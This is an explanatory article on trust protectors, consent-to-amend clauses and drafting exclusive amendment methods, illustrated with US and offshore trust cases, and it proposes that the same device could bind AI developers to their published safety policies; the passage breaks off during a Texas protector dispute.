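# Trust protectors and consent-to-amend clauses, and their use for AI safety policies

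## Trusts, protectors and AI safety policies

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person owns property but must manage it for the benefit of others. The person who sets it up writes its terms and may name an outsider, often called a trust protector, whose agreement the manager needs before doing certain things. A term that requires this agreement is a consent clause, and the outsider is the consent-holder. The clause may cover a payment, a sale of shares or a change to the terms themselves. Requiring consent to changes is also relevant to AI safety policies, because companies that build advanced AI can ordinarily rewrite the safety rules they publish for their own conduct.

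### A family trust, and why it resists change

William Bonardi died in March 2002, leaving a wife, Donna, and two daughters aged eighteen and sixteen. After some specific gifts, his will put half of the rest of his estate into a trust for Donna, with a friend, Stephen Pellino, as trustee. Pellino had to pay Donna the income for the rest of her life. He could also give her some of the capital if he thought it advisable, and whatever was left at her death would go to the daughters.

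In trust law, Bonardi was the settlor, the person who creates a trust and sets its terms. Pellino was the trustee, who legally owns the property and must manage it under those terms. Donna and her daughters were the beneficiaries, the people for whose benefit he held it, and the will was the trust document. Pellino was also a fiduciary, someone who must use a power loyally for others and for the purpose for which it was given. A settlor can also create a trust while alive. According to *The Uniform Trust Code (2000)* (English, 2002), a guide to a model statute for the American states, he can transfer property to a trustee or declare that he now holds his own property on trust. The guide also reports that commercial trusts, such as pension and mutual funds, hold far more American wealth than trusts for family gifts do.

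Two years after Bonardi's death, the family wanted to end his trust. Donna said that chronic medical problems kept her from working full-time and that she needed more money. Pellino replied that he was already paying her $4,545 a month from a trust that earned $2,845 a month. In May 2004 her daughters gave up their claim to the capital so that she could have all of it at once. With mother and daughters in agreement, a trial judge ended the trust.

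A New Jersey appeal court reversed that decision. CALI's casebook chapter *Modification and Termination of Trusts* reprints the judgment. The court found that Bonardi had meant to keep the capital for his daughters, or for their children if they died first, and to supplement Donna's earnings without replacing them. Ending the trust would have defeated both aims. By then the daughters were twenty and eighteen and lived with their mother, and under the will neither could take her share before she was twenty-five.

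The rule behind the decision goes back to *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 Massachusetts case in which the court refused to give a son his fund before the age set by the trust. Under that rule, beneficiaries cannot end a trust early while a material purpose of the settlor remains unfulfilled. Many places now apply the same test to smaller changes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, even unanimous beneficiaries may modify a trust only if a court concludes that the change is consistent with every material purpose. The rule makes sense from Bonardi's side, because he had no later chance to object, and his limits on access to the money would have achieved little if the people they restricted could agree among themselves to lift them.

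A trust that is hard to change can still be changed in several ways. The settlor can keep a right to revoke it, or give a beneficiary or an independent third party the power to alter it. A living settlor and all the beneficiaries can usually have the terms changed if they agree. Maine's statute requires a court to approve such a change, even if it conflicts with a material purpose of the trust, as long as the court finds it is in the beneficiaries' best interests. Courts can also adjust terms when circumstances arise that the settlor did not anticipate, and some trustees may move the property into a second trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. A settlor who wants one particular person to have a say over changes therefore has to write that into the trust and consider the other routes as well.

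### Where protectors came from

Pellino was a friend, and he could tell the court what had worried Bonardi, including the thought of a future husband of Donna's living on the money. A settlor who places a trust offshore, where neither settlor nor family lives, usually gives up that kind of trustee. Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, a judgment of the Privy Council in London on an appeal from Bermuda, explain that such settlors generally have to appoint local trust companies, which rarely know the family well. Guernsey Finance's *The development of the use and role of protectors in Guernsey trusts* adds a more commercial reason for having a protector, which is that it reassured cautious settlors who were new to trusts and uneasy about giving a trustee unrestricted control of their assets. The settlor could appoint a relative, an old adviser or another company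 to watch the trustee.

The judges in the Bermuda case call the family involved the X family. In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of its trusts. The beneficiaries, who lived in England, did not know the new trustees well, and by early 1991 the family and its advisers were discussing protectors. They added them over the next few years under a scheme named "Operation Protector". The trusts now hold billions of pounds, and a dispute over how freely their protectors may refuse consent reached the Privy Council.

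Briggs and Richards find a consensus among practitioners that protectors have been common offshore since the mid to late 1980s, and Guernsey Finance gives the same years. Marshall (2013), in *Trusts & Estates Law*, begins the account in the 1990s, when wealthy Americans set up foreign trusts to shield their own assets from creditors, which nearly every state then forbade at home. Marshall is describing when Americans adopted protectors, so the earlier date is the better one for their origin. The underlying idea is older, since English courts were dealing in the 1940s with outsiders who could direct trustees, and American lawyers were writing about "trust advisers" by 1965.

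In the United States, protectors took on a second role. Some states now allow trusts to last for centuries, and Marshall describes settlors who appoint protectors to such trusts so that someone can respond to events no drafter could foresee. A protector can thus preserve a trust's terms or allow them to change, depending on the protector's powers.

### What protectors can do

Briggs and Richards stress that a protector's powers vary from trust to trust. Very often the trustee needs the protector's consent before paying out capital. Protectors can also commonly appoint, remove or veto trustees, add or exclude beneficiaries, control what information beneficiaries receive, or change the law that governs the trust. Trusts less often require the protector's consent before the trustee deals in particular shares. The X family's trusts require it because together they own a large block of a company's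 shares, and the block carries more influence if the trustees vote it as one.

American lists run longer. Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, set out the powers that the drafters of the Uniform Directed Trust Act had in mind. That act is a model statute of 2017 on trusts in which someone other than the trustee holds power, and its drafters compiled the list from every existing state statute and from clauses that practitioners sent them. It includes:

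- directing investments and voting the trust's shares
- amending, ending or decanting the trust
- deciding whether a beneficiary or trustee has lost mental capacity
- determining whether an event that affects the trust has happened
- giving permission before a trustee may use a power
- suing on the trust's behalf, or releasing a trustee from liability.

"Protector" is, in the words of Briggs and Richards, "not a term of art", meaning that it has no fixed legal content. The law gives every trustee a known set of duties, but it has not yet done so for protectors. In the United States the rules vary by state, and Huber (2017), in *Trust Protectors*, calls the state statutes diverse, inconsistent and arguably incomplete. In South Dakota, a protector is anyone the trust document appoints as one, and is not a fiduciary unless the document provides otherwise. Under the uniform act, anyone other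 than a serving trustee who holds a power over the trust is, with some exceptions, a "trust director", whatever the document calls them, and has the same duties as a trustee in a similar position.

Morley and Sitkoff note that neither the uniform act nor Delaware's influential statute gives a protector a standard set of powers. Under either, a settlor who names a protector without specifying any powers has given that person none.

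### Notice, consent, direction and amendment

If Bonardi had named his sister as protector of Donna's trust, he could have given her any of four kinds of power. They are easiest to tell apart by what would happen if she did nothing.

With a right to notice, Pellino would have to tell her before he paid out capital, but he could still pay if she objected. Charity law already works this way in many American states, where a trustee must notify the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, before taking certain steps that affect a charitable gift.

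If she had a power of consent, Pellino could not pay until she agreed, so her silence would block the payment. She could not make him pay, because he would have to propose the payment. The clause can be very short. For example, the X family's trustees may not distribute capital "without obtaining the prior written consent of the Protectorate", meaning the protectors as a body.

A power of direction would let her tell Pellino to make a payment, and he would have to make it. Without an instruction, he would carry on as before. A power of amendment would go further by letting her rewrite the terms herself, for example to lower the daughters' age from twenty-five to twenty-one. Until she did, the terms would stay as Bonardi left them.

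A trustee's duties depend on which power an outsider holds over the trust. According to the official comments in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019), which adopts the uniform act, a trustee must follow a direction, get permission where it is required, and help carry out an amendment and then obey the new terms. The trustee must not comply if doing so would be wilful misconduct on the trustee's own part. The act uses "power of direction" for nearly every power an outsider can hold over a trust, including vetoes, but below, "direction" means only the power to give instructions.

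Requiring consent is usually the best fit for someone who wants a trust's terms to hold but still be changeable for good reason. A trustee who only has to give notice can still make the change. A power to direct or amend puts a new person in charge, and a sister with a power to amend could dismantle the trust as easily as protect it. A consent-holder can block a change but cannot start one, though she may also block a good one.

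In practice, a power to consent can become a power to direct. If the sister turned down every proposal except the one she favoured, she would in effect be deciding for Pellino. The Royal Court of Jersey, in a 2021 judgment that Briggs and Richards quote, treated such conduct as a misuse of the power. An outsider also needs the facts to judge a proposal. Under the uniform act, a trustee must give the outsider information reasonably related to both their roles, whether or not the outsider asks for it.

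### The problem of AI safety policies

An AI developer's safety policy is its published rules on how it tests its models for severe risks and responds to any it finds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A typical policy commits the company to test, for instance, whether a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If the results cross a stated threshold, the company promises to add safeguards or hold the model back.

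A company's board or executives approve its AI safety policy and can ordinarily replace it later. Some changes will be improvements, since tests go out of date and a threshold set too early may prove wrong. But the people who decide on changes are also the people the policy burdens, and it burdens them most when a test has just gone badly or a competitor is about to release something better. Permanently freezing the policy would be a poor solution. Settlors of long-lived trusts face a similar difficulty, and many of them have appointed a protector to address it.

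The question is whether a developer can make a named outsider's consent a condition of changing its safety policy, and whether a court would enforce that condition. Trust law clearly allows the first. All sides in the X family's case accepted that a settlor may choose what role a protector plays, and under the uniform act a settlor may validly require a trustee to get an outsider's permission. Just as a protector can have the power to determine that an event has happened, an outsider could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

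A company policy, however, is not a trust. It has no settlor, trust property or beneficiaries, and some of these gaps are more serious than others.

The lack of beneficiaries is probably the easiest problem to manage. A safety policy protects the public at large, and no member of the public has a defined share and a right to be heard about it, as Bonardi's daughters did. Trusts for the care of a pet have a similar problem, yet every American state allows them. According to the comments to the uniform act, most of the statutes let a person named in the trust document enforce them. A drafter can similarly name someone to enforce a safety policy, though pet trust law will not itself give that person a right to sue.

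The lack of property matters more. Pellino held a fund, and the dispute was over whether money should leave it. A court can forbid a payment or order a trustee to restore money he wrongly paid out. A safety policy governs what a company does, such as which tests it runs and when it releases a model, and no money is held in trust to back it. A court order that arrives after the release may come too late to do much good.

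The most serious difficulty is that an AI safety policy has no separate settlor. Bonardi made the rules that Pellino had to follow, and had died by the time anyone wanted them changed, whereas a developer makes the rules it follows. The closest thing in trust law is the revocable trust, whose settlor has kept the right to cancel it. The parallel is discouraging because, under the Maine code, to the extent that a trust is revocable, the beneficiaries' rights are subject to the settlor's control and the trustee owes duties only to the settlor. A developer could set up a real trust to supply some of what is missing, as Anthropic has done for choosing some of its directors, but the policy would still belong to the company. A consent clause has to take away a power that the company's managers would otherwise keep, in a form that still binds them or their successors once they regret it.

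## Making consent the only way to amend

A settlor can require someone's consent to amendments and still leave a way to amend without it. The first drafting task is therefore the amendment clause, where the word "only" can determine whether consent is required for every amendment.

If a settlor keeps a power to change a trust only with the consent of a beneficiary, the trustee or a third person, he cannot change it without that consent. This basic rule appears in comment e to section 331 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), an influential summary of American trust law.

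The Illinois Appellate Court's *Dallinger v. Abel* (1990) shows how strictly a court can apply a consent requirement. Paul Dallinger set up a trust in 1978 and kept the right to amend it, but once anyone else held a certificate for a share, "any amendment of this agreement shall require the unanimous consent of each beneficiary". Before he issued any certificates, he amended the trust to divide it at his death among all his grandchildren. He then gave certificates to three of them, the daughters of his daughter Martha Abel. A fourth grandchild, Cynthia, was born in October 1981 and received none. Five months later he signed an amendment that left the trust to the other three by name, without asking them to consent. He died in 1986.

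Abel, the trustee, argued that the missing consent was a technicality because the three girls were the only certificate holders and the amendment plainly favoured them. The court replied that excusing consent whenever the consent-holder stood to gain would create "enormous potential for abuse", and it declined to ask why Dallinger had wanted consent. The amendment, which would have benefited the girls at Cynthia's expense, failed because they had not signed a consent. Cynthia won even though she had no right of consent herself.

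The court started, though, from the premise that a method of amendment described in a trust is the only method. Dallinger's clause did not contain the word "only" or "exclusive". Illinois has since enacted a trust code with its own section on the subject, reprinted in FindLaw's *Revocation or amendment of revocable trust*. In many other states, the premise no longer holds.

### The amendment without a notary

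Jeane Bertsch created a revocable trust in California in 2015. It reserved her right to revoke or amend it "by an acknowledged instrument in writing", which meant a document signed before a notary. In 2016 she signed a notarized amendment that provided for her niece, Brianna Haggerty. In 2018 she signed another amendment but did not have it notarized. It left half of her assets to a list of beneficiaries that included the Union of Concerned Scientists and omitted Haggerty. After Bertsch's death, Haggerty challenged the 2018 amendment.

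Liu's opinion for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Haggerty v. Thornton* (2024) upheld Bertsch's amendment under two sections of the state's Probate Code. Section 15401 lets a settlor revoke a trust either by the trust's own method or by the statutory method, a signed writing delivered to the trustee. The statutory method is unavailable only if the trust explicitly makes its own method exclusive. Section 15402 lets the settlor amend the trust by the procedure for revocation, unless the trust "provides otherwise". The statutory method needs no notary, so Bertsch's amendment was valid if she was free to use that method.

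The lower courts had disagreed about what "provides otherwise" meant. In *King v. Lynch* (2012) and several cases that followed it, courts held that a trust provided otherwise if it had its own amendment procedure, and that the settlor had to follow that procedure. A dissenting judge in *King*, drawing on a 2004 case, thought the trust had to make its procedure explicitly exclusive. The Court of Appeal in Haggerty's case agreed with the dissent, but added that a trust would also provide otherwise if it treated amendment and revocation differently.

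The Supreme Court sided with the dissent and rejected that addition. Liu read the statute to mean that a trust "provides otherwise" only if it contradicts the statutory permission, and offering one way to amend does not contradict offering another. The statute's history supported this reading. The state law commission it came from had recognised that some settlors want a demanding procedure to protect them from later senility or pressure, while other settlors are competent but forget what their trust requires. As a compromise, the commission chose to hold settlors to the demanding procedure only if the trust explicitly excluded the alternative. Bertsch's trust said that she "may" amend it by an acknowledged document, so the 2018 amendment succeeded. It would have failed if the trust had said "may only".

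Haggerty also argued that amending a trust should be harder than revoking it. She said a dishonest carer gains nothing from a revocation, because the property then goes to the family, but can gain all of it from an amendment. The opposing beneficiaries answered that the carer could persuade the settlor to revoke the trust and make a new one. For the same reason, a consent clause that covers amendment but not revocation is easy to evade. Finally, Haggerty argued that *King* had been the prevailing law when Bertsch made her trust. The court applied its own reading anyway, so older California trusts may have weaker amendment clauses than their drafters supposed.

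Commentary since then has been mostly about wording. Best Best & Krieger's *How to Navigate Trust Amendments When Probate Code Compliance Meets Trust Failure* (2024) advises that a signed and delivered document is enough to amend a trust, without a notary, unless the trust makes its own method exclusive. The litigator Holly Gilani, in Bloomberg Government's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Trust Amendment Standards* (2025), lists questions the court left open: whether "shall" or "must" is enough to exclude the statutory method, what counts as delivery when the settlor is also the trustee, and whether a court could uphold an amendment that clearly expresses the settlor's wishes but doesn't follow the trust's exclusive method.

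### When the missing signature is the consent-holder's

A notary checks who is signing, not whether the change is wise. The trust in the California Court of Appeal's *Cundall v. Mitchell-Clyde* (2020) required a more consequential signature, that of a lawyer. John Martin signed the trust in February 2009. His neighbour Frances Diaz, a lawyer, had drawn it up, and its sole beneficiary was another neighbour, Robert Cundall, who was remodelling Martin's house. Any revocation or amendment had to be in writing and "signed by the Grantor and his attorney, Frances L. Diaz".

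Martin soon turned against them both and told a new lawyer he thought they had stolen from him. In May he revoked the trust in a one-sentence document that only he signed, and made a new trust for other people. After Martin died, Cundall argued that Diaz was a trust protector whose approval Martin had needed, and that the statute offered another method of revoking but did not change who had authority to revoke. The court rejected this distinction between method and authority, because a method can include the people who must take part in it. Nothing in the trust made Diaz's signature the exclusive method, so Martin could revoke without it.

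The court also explained that a statement is explicit only if the reader doesn't have to infer anything. That suggests an answer to Gilani's first question, since a reader would have to infer "and in no other way" from "shall." The court added that a settlor who wants a protector's approval to be indispensable need only state that it is the exclusive method.

Martin's case is also the best argument against exclusive wording, which would have required him to get the signature of someone he suspected of theft and who was trying to have him psychiatrically evaluated. Martin may have been wrong about Diaz and Cundall, since the trial judge thought the evidence too thin to infer that they had been scheming for the estate, but he was of sound mind and wanted to change his plans. A settlor can reduce the risk of being blocked in this way by choosing the consent-holder carefully and providing for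 a replacement. Non-exclusive wording let Martin change his plans, but it does not protect a settlor who really is under pressure.

### The uniform rule and irrevocable trusts

The Uniform Trust Code, on which many states base their law, is looser than California's statute. Under section 602(c), the settlor of a revocable trust may amend it by "substantial compliance" with the trust's own method. If the trust has no method, or has one that is not expressly exclusive, he may also amend it by a later will that refers to the trust, or by any other method that shows his intention by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require.

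Mark Douglas's trust in New Hampshire provided that amendments "shall be effective when executed by the Grantor". In August 2016, seriously ill, he emailed his lawyer instructions for a third amendment. The lawyer replied with a summary, Douglas sent back small corrections, and he died two days later without signing anything. In *In re The Omega Trust*, Hantz Marconi (2022) held that "shall" did not make signature the exclusive method and that emails could in principle amend the trust. The opinion contrasted this wording with the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, whose example of an exclusive clause uses the words "only by". The case went back for a hearing, where a judge found that the emails had not amended the trust. According to Casemine's *Strict Adherence Required for Amendments to Revocable Trusts*, the state's Supreme Court upheld that finding because the evidence of Douglas's intention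 was not clear and convincing. The litigation had by then lasted five years, and including the word "only" in the clause would probably have prevented it.

Some states are stricter. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Revocation or amendment of revocable trust*, a settlor must follow the trust's method if it has one. In New York, the court in *In re Mordecai* held that a settlor may not ignore conditions that the trust clearly sets out. Drafters in these states should use exclusive wording anyway, because another state's law could later govern the trust.

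Even when a trust makes its amendment method exclusive, a court may accept substantial compliance with that method. The official comment to section 602 allows a court to excuse the lack of a required notarization if the settlor has otherwise followed an exclusive method. A missing consent is hard to describe as a technical defect, and *Dallinger* is a good precedent against treating it as one. Because the terms of the trust override section 602, the drafter can settle the point by stating that nothing substitutes for consent.

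All these fallback rules apply only to revocable trusts. Under the uniform code, a trust is revocable if the settlor can revoke it without the consent of the trustee or of anyone with an adverse interest, such as a beneficiary who would lose by the revocation. Requiring such a beneficiary's consent may therefore take the trust outside section 602. An independent protector has no adverse interest, so requiring the protector's consent leaves the trust revocable and the fallback rules available, which makes a loosely worded consent clause easier to bypass. Arizona's definition, as AZCourtHelp gives it, excludes trusts that need anyone's consent, whether or not that person has an adverse interest. Both definitions are somewhat circular, because whether the settlor needs consent may itself depend on whether the fallback rules apply. A clause that makes consent the only way to amend avoids this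 problem.

The settlor of an irrevocable trust has no general power to amend it and no statutory method to fall back on, so any power to amend under the document must come from the document itself. Older Kansas law applied the same rule to revocable trusts, which the settlor could amend only if the trust document reserved that power. Nuss (2004) applied that law in *Godley v. Valley View State Bank* and stated that a settlor who reserves a power to amend only in a particular manner can amend only in that manner. The rule concerns settlors, but similar reasoning should apply when an irrevocable trust lets a trustee amend with a protector's consent. The consent requirement is therefore probably secure even without the word "only". Exclusive wording is still useful because long trusts often contain a second power, perhaps to make "administrative" changes, that a trustee could interpret too broadly.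 It also helps because many trusts begin as revocable and become irrevocable when the settlor dies, so one clause has to work in both periods. Exclusive wording will not by itself stop changes made by a court, by the beneficiaries or by decanting.

### Which changes, and what counts as consent

The simplest clause requires consent to every amendment. This leaves little to argue about, but the consent-holder has to approve even the correction of a misspelt name. A clause can instead list the terms that need consent, and courts are likely to treat such a list as complete.

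Mariza Toliver's trust, the subject of *Godley*, required the trustee's written consent to any amendment that increased its obligations or changed its rights or duties. In March 1998 she signed an amendment that made Merrill Lynch the trustee and replaced her three stepchildren as final beneficiaries with two of her carers and another person. She died three weeks later, and Merrill Lynch declined to act. The stepchildren argued that the whole amendment failed without Merrill Lynch's consent. Nuss held that the clause protected the trustee against new burdens and gave it no veto over who received the property. A drafter who lists the changes that need consent should therefore state what happens to a document that mixes listed and unlisted changes. The safest rule is that the whole document fails without consent.

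A clause can also require consent only for changes that loosen the terms. This lets the settlor tighten them freely, but someone has to decide which changes loosen them. A single amendment might do both, for example by raising the age at which children receive capital from twenty-five to thirty while letting the trustee pay them early for "any good reason". The clause could require every amendment to go to the consent-holder, and require her consent unless she confirms in writing that the amendment only tightens the terms. That is nearly the same as requiring consent for every amendment, which may be simpler.

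Whatever its scope, the clause must require consent for changes to itself, to the definitions it relies on and to the choice of consent-holder. Otherwise the settlor can first delete the requirement and then make the restricted change without consent. The clause should cover revocation for the same reason.

Consent should also come before the change. In *Woodward v. Ameritrust*, a 1984 federal case that Nuss followed, a mother sent her bank an amendment giving her two sisters an income from the trust ahead of her daughter. The bank returned it unsigned with comments, and signed only after she had died. The court upheld the amendment because the trust did not make the bank's consent a condition of amending, and only let a bank that disagreed end the trust. If the trust had required consent but allowed the bank to give it late, the bank would have been choosing, after the mother's death, who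 received the income. The clause should provide that no amendment takes effect until the consent-holder has agreed, and that later approval does not cure the lack of prior consent.

Consent should be in writing, signed, and attached to the exact text approved. In the New Hampshire case, Douglas's trust protector had helped him write the email to his lawyer. His trust did not require her consent to amendments. If it had required consent without specifying a form, someone could have argued that her help counted as consent.

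The consent-holder also has to know what she is approving. The trustee's duty to inform her is of limited use in a revocable trust, where the settlor is usually the one proposing the change. The clause should require that she receive the old and new text, the reasons for the change, and an account of who gains and loses. It should make consent given without these invalid.

If silence counts as consent after, say, thirty days, the consent-holder has only a right to object, and loses it if she is ill or the letter is lost. If silence counts as refusal, a negligent consent-holder can block a sensible change indefinitely. For a settlor who wants the terms to hold, refusal is the better default, together with a deadline for answering and a way to replace someone who repeatedly misses it.

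### A weak clause and its repair

Take an imaginary settlor, Helen Marsh, who puts her house and savings into a revocable trust for her two nieces, with a bank as trustee. She worries that she may become easy to influence, so she wants her friend David Orr, a retired accountant, to approve any change. Her first draft reads:

> Helen Marsh may amend this trust by a written document signed by her and by David Orr.

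Six years later a lodger persuades her to sign a single page: "I amend my trust so that my house goes to Paul Reed." She hands it to the bank, and Orr hears nothing about it. In California the amendment is valid, because it is a signed writing delivered to the trustee and her clause is not explicitly exclusive. Under the uniform code it is valid if the page is clear and convincing evidence of what she intended, which it may well be. The nieces would then have to prove undue influence, the difficulty she had hoped to spare them. Her second draft reads:

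> 1. Helen Marsh may amend or revoke this trust, in whole or in part, only by a document that she signs after David Orr has consented to it in writing. This method is exclusive, and no other method has any effect, including one that a statute would otherwise allow.
> 2. Before asking for consent, she must give David Orr the full text of the change, her reasons, and a statement of who gains and who loses by it. Consent given without them is invalid.
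> 3. David Orr consents only by signing a copy of the full text. If he has not signed within thirty days, he has refused. Later approval does not validate a document that she signed without his consent.
> 4. Consent is a condition of every change, including a change to this clause or to the person whose consent it requires. Evidence of her intention does not replace consent.

Reed's page now fails under California's statute, because the first paragraph is explicitly exclusive. It should also fail under the uniform code, because the fourth paragraph makes it hard to dismiss the missing consent as a technicality. Revoking the trust and making a new one fails for the same reasons. But if another term lets her withdraw property whenever she likes, she can take the house out of the trust and give it to Reed without amending anything, so that term needs the same consent requirement.

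## Appointing the person who must consent

Helen Marsh's second draft requires the consent of David Orr, a retired accountant. If he dies before her, the clause, read literally, stops her from ever changing the trust again. A court that found this absurd might decide that the consent requirement ended with his death, which would leave no obstacle to someone like Paul Reed. Marsh can avoid both outcomes by making the role an office, with Orr as its first holder and rules in the trust for replacing him and for handling any vacancy.

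The X family's trusts have such rules in a schedule that forms part of nearly every deed. Briggs and Richards set out or summarise the schedule paragraph by paragraph. Its early paragraphs contain the strict consent requirement for capital payments and the family company's shares. Later paragraphs allow that requirement to lapse, and a drafter can learn more from them than from the veto.

### The empty office

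In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man appeal of the 1990s, the trustees needed a protector's consent to use several crucial powers, and the trust could not function without a protector. The court held that it could appoint one, just as it could appoint a trustee. The judges also had to decide whether the protector's power was personal or fiduciary. That distinction probably matters for Orr, because a court can easily fill an office but has less reason to replace a trusted friend to whom Marsh gave a personal privilege. Her clause should therefore require the consent of "the consent-holder" and then name Orr as the first.

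Paragraph 12 of the X family's schedule offers another way to avoid going to court. While there is no protector, the trustees may read the deed as if it had no consent requirements. The purpose is sensible, since a beneficiary who needs money should not have to wait for an appointment. But under paragraph 11 a protector can resign by writing to the trustees, and if no protector has appointed a successor, the trustees have a default power to appoint one. The trustees can then decide when to fill the office, and the veto does not restrain them until they do. A trustee who left the office empty to avoid the veto would probably be misusing a fiduciary power, but a beneficiary would still have to discover this and prove the motive, perhaps after the money had gone.

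A clause about amendments can be stricter than a clause about payments, because a family can usually wait a few months for new terms. Marsh could write, "While nobody holds the office, no change may take effect." She then needs a quick way to fill the office, such as naming two successors who have already agreed to serve, and an outside body that must choose someone within thirty days if neither can serve.

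If the settlor names nobody, the law may determine who fills the role. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, the rules on replacing a trustee also apply to an outsider who holds a power over the trust. The Uniform Trust Code lets the beneficiaries of a family trust fill a vacant trusteeship by unanimous agreement if the trust document names no successor. In a trust like William Bonardi's, this rule would let the people who wanted to end the trust pick the person whose consent they needed.

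### More than one holder

Appointing several people protects against one person's illness, bad judgement or private grudge. Whether it also strengthens the veto depends on the voting rule.

Under paragraph 13, the X family's protectors must decide unanimously. If they cannot agree on whether to consent, the trustees may go ahead without their consent after consulting each protector and considering their views. A veto therefore requires every protector to refuse, and a single dissenter leaves them with little more than a right to be consulted. Each protector may also appoint additional protectors under paragraph 11, and each addition makes a unanimous refusal harder to reach.

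A panel that can block a change only by unanimous refusal may block fewer harmful changes than a single holder would. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder would refuse a harmful change 80% of the time. If three holders judge independently, all three refuse it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

| Rule | Harmful changes blocked | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 80% | 10% |
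| Three holders; a block needs all three to refuse (the X family's rule) | 51% | 0.1% |
| Three holders; consent needs two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| Three holders; consent needs all three | 99% | 27% |

In practice, three friends of the same settlor who read the same papers will often make the same mistake, so any panel's results will be closer to those of a single holder. Even so, requiring two consents out of three is probably the best general rule, though a settlor who fears a harmful change far more than a missed improvement can require all three. Either way, the document should state that anything short of the required number of consents is a refusal.

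### Waiver, release and resignation

Paragraph 8 lets the X family's protectors release or restrict any of their powers, including their veto, by deed, temporarily or permanently. They can also waive the consent requirement, for one decision or in general, and may do so in writing before or after the trustees have decided.

A permanent release allows one holder to end a protection that the settlor meant to last for generations, and would leave any successor with nothing to do. A general waiver is harder to notice, because the trust still has a protector. A waiver given afterwards encourages the trustees to act before asking, by which point refusing would mean undoing a completed transaction. It would also defeat the rule in Marsh's draft that later approval cannot validate a change she signed without consent.

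Counsel for one branch of the family suggested innocent uses for the power, such as in urgent cases or for a step the protectors had approved before. Briggs and Richards were not persuaded. They thought it odd to let a watchdog stand down whenever it chose, and took this as one sign that the protectors had a wider role than checking legality. The consent-holder can answer an urgent proposal quickly and sign again for a repeated one, so Marsh's document should state that it cannot waive, release or delegate the power to consent.

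She cannot make anyone serve indefinitely, so Orr must be able to resign. His resignation should take effect when a successor accepts, or after ninety days if nobody has. Any pending proposal should then go to the successor as a new request, so that a resignation never counts as consent.

### Pay, conflicts and removal

The X family's protectors are paid professionals. Briggs and Richards think this probably obliges the protectors to use reasonable care and skill, subject to any immunity in the deeds. Most of the deeds do not indemnify them against losses from lawsuits. The first judge in the case observed that professionals usually refuse to make substantive decisions without such an indemnity. These protectors evidently accepted the role without one, but an unpaid friend has more reason to worry. Where a document does not cover costs and advisers, the uniform act allows an outsider to hire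 advisers and recover reasonable costs from the trust, if doing so is appropriate to the power. Marsh should still put these rights in the document, and fix Orr's fee in advance at the same amount whether he consents or refuses. If the person proposing a change could also delay payment of Orr's bills, Orr might consent to save himself money.

A consent-holder should also have no stake in pleasing the people she checks. Such a stake can arise from ordinary business, as it did in Missouri's first dispute over a protector's duties. A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic, and in 1999 the settlement of his lawsuit went into a trust for his care. J. Michael Ponder, the lawyer who had won the settlement, became protector, with power to remove and appoint trustees. When the original trustees resigned, he appointed Patrick Davis, another lawyer, along with Davis's firm and a third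 trustee, Daniel Rau. *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Ponder* (2013) reports that the new trustees had referred clients to Ponder for years, and that he shared some of the resulting fees with Davis and his firm. When Ponder resigned in 2001, he chose his own successor and a replacement for Davis.

A clause can disqualify anyone who has recently worked for, or received referrals from, the settlor, the trustee or a person who would benefit from the amendment. It should apply the same test to successors, because an outgoing protector with a conflict of interest may choose someone who shares it.

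Beneficiaries are an awkward choice because they usually gain or lose by what they approve. In *Vena v. Vena* (2008), an Illinois court refused to enforce a term that let a majority of beneficiaries release a trustee from liability, because the minority had no remedy if the majority abused this power. Morley and Sitkoff explain that the uniform act would reverse this result by making the majority owe fiduciary duties to the minority. The act exempts a beneficiary who holds a power from fiduciary duty only to the extent that the power affects her own interest or that of someone she legally represents.

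The power to remove the consent-holder deserves as much care as the veto. The uniform act excludes powers to appoint or remove trustees and outside power-holders, so whoever can dismiss the consent-holder owes no fiduciary duties under the act when doing so, and needs no reason unless the document sets conditions. If Marsh could dismiss Orr at will, Reed could get around Orr's veto by persuading Marsh to do so. But removal has to be possible, as John Martin's quarrel with the lawyer who drew up his trust showed. The document could let a court or a named neutral body remove Orr for misconduct, incapacity or repeated failure to answer.

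Courts may intervene even without such a term. In 2012 beneficiaries of the A and B Trusts in Jersey asked the Royal Court to remove their protector because their relations with him had broken down beyond repair. Nearly all the other adult beneficiaries also wanted him removed. The judge attributed the breakdown to the protector's view of himself as "the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". The protector had testified that he was bound to ensure that the trustees broadly followed those wishes. The court removed him, holding that his paramount duty was to the beneficiaries and that a protector with his limited powers only had to try to ensure that the trustees gave the settlor's wishes due regard.

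### Loyal to whom

This ruling is less troubling than it looks for anyone who appoints a consent-holder to preserve the settlor's plan. The wishes in the Jersey case lay outside the terms, and trustees must consider such wishes but need not follow them, whereas a power to refuse amendments protects the terms themselves. If a settlor wants the consent-holder to give weight to some aim, such as keeping capital from the children until they are thirty, the aim should appear in the document as a purpose of the power, because a private letter would not be enough.

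The parties in the X family's case agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries. Briggs and Richards explain that fiduciary duties forbid the protectors to profit from the role or act under a conflict of interest, and require them to use each power for its proper purpose. The protectors owe loyalty to the beneficiaries, not the settlor. They cannot use the veto as leverage, for instance by withholding consent to one payment until the trustees give way on a matter that does not need consent. The protectors may approve a payment to one beneficiary despite owing loyalty to all of them, because what the duty requires depends on their role.

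A Texas lawsuit brought by Suzanne Ron shows how little a protector might owe the settlor. In 2012 she created a trust for her three children, with her husband Avishai as trustee and Gary Stein as protector. The trust document gave Stein his authority in a fiduciary capacity and described him as helping, if needed, to achieve her objectives. He could add as a beneficiary any descendant of Avishai's parents, including Avishai himself. After the couple divorced, she sued, alleging that Stein had made Avishai a beneficiary to help him move about $1.3 million of the couple's property into the trust.

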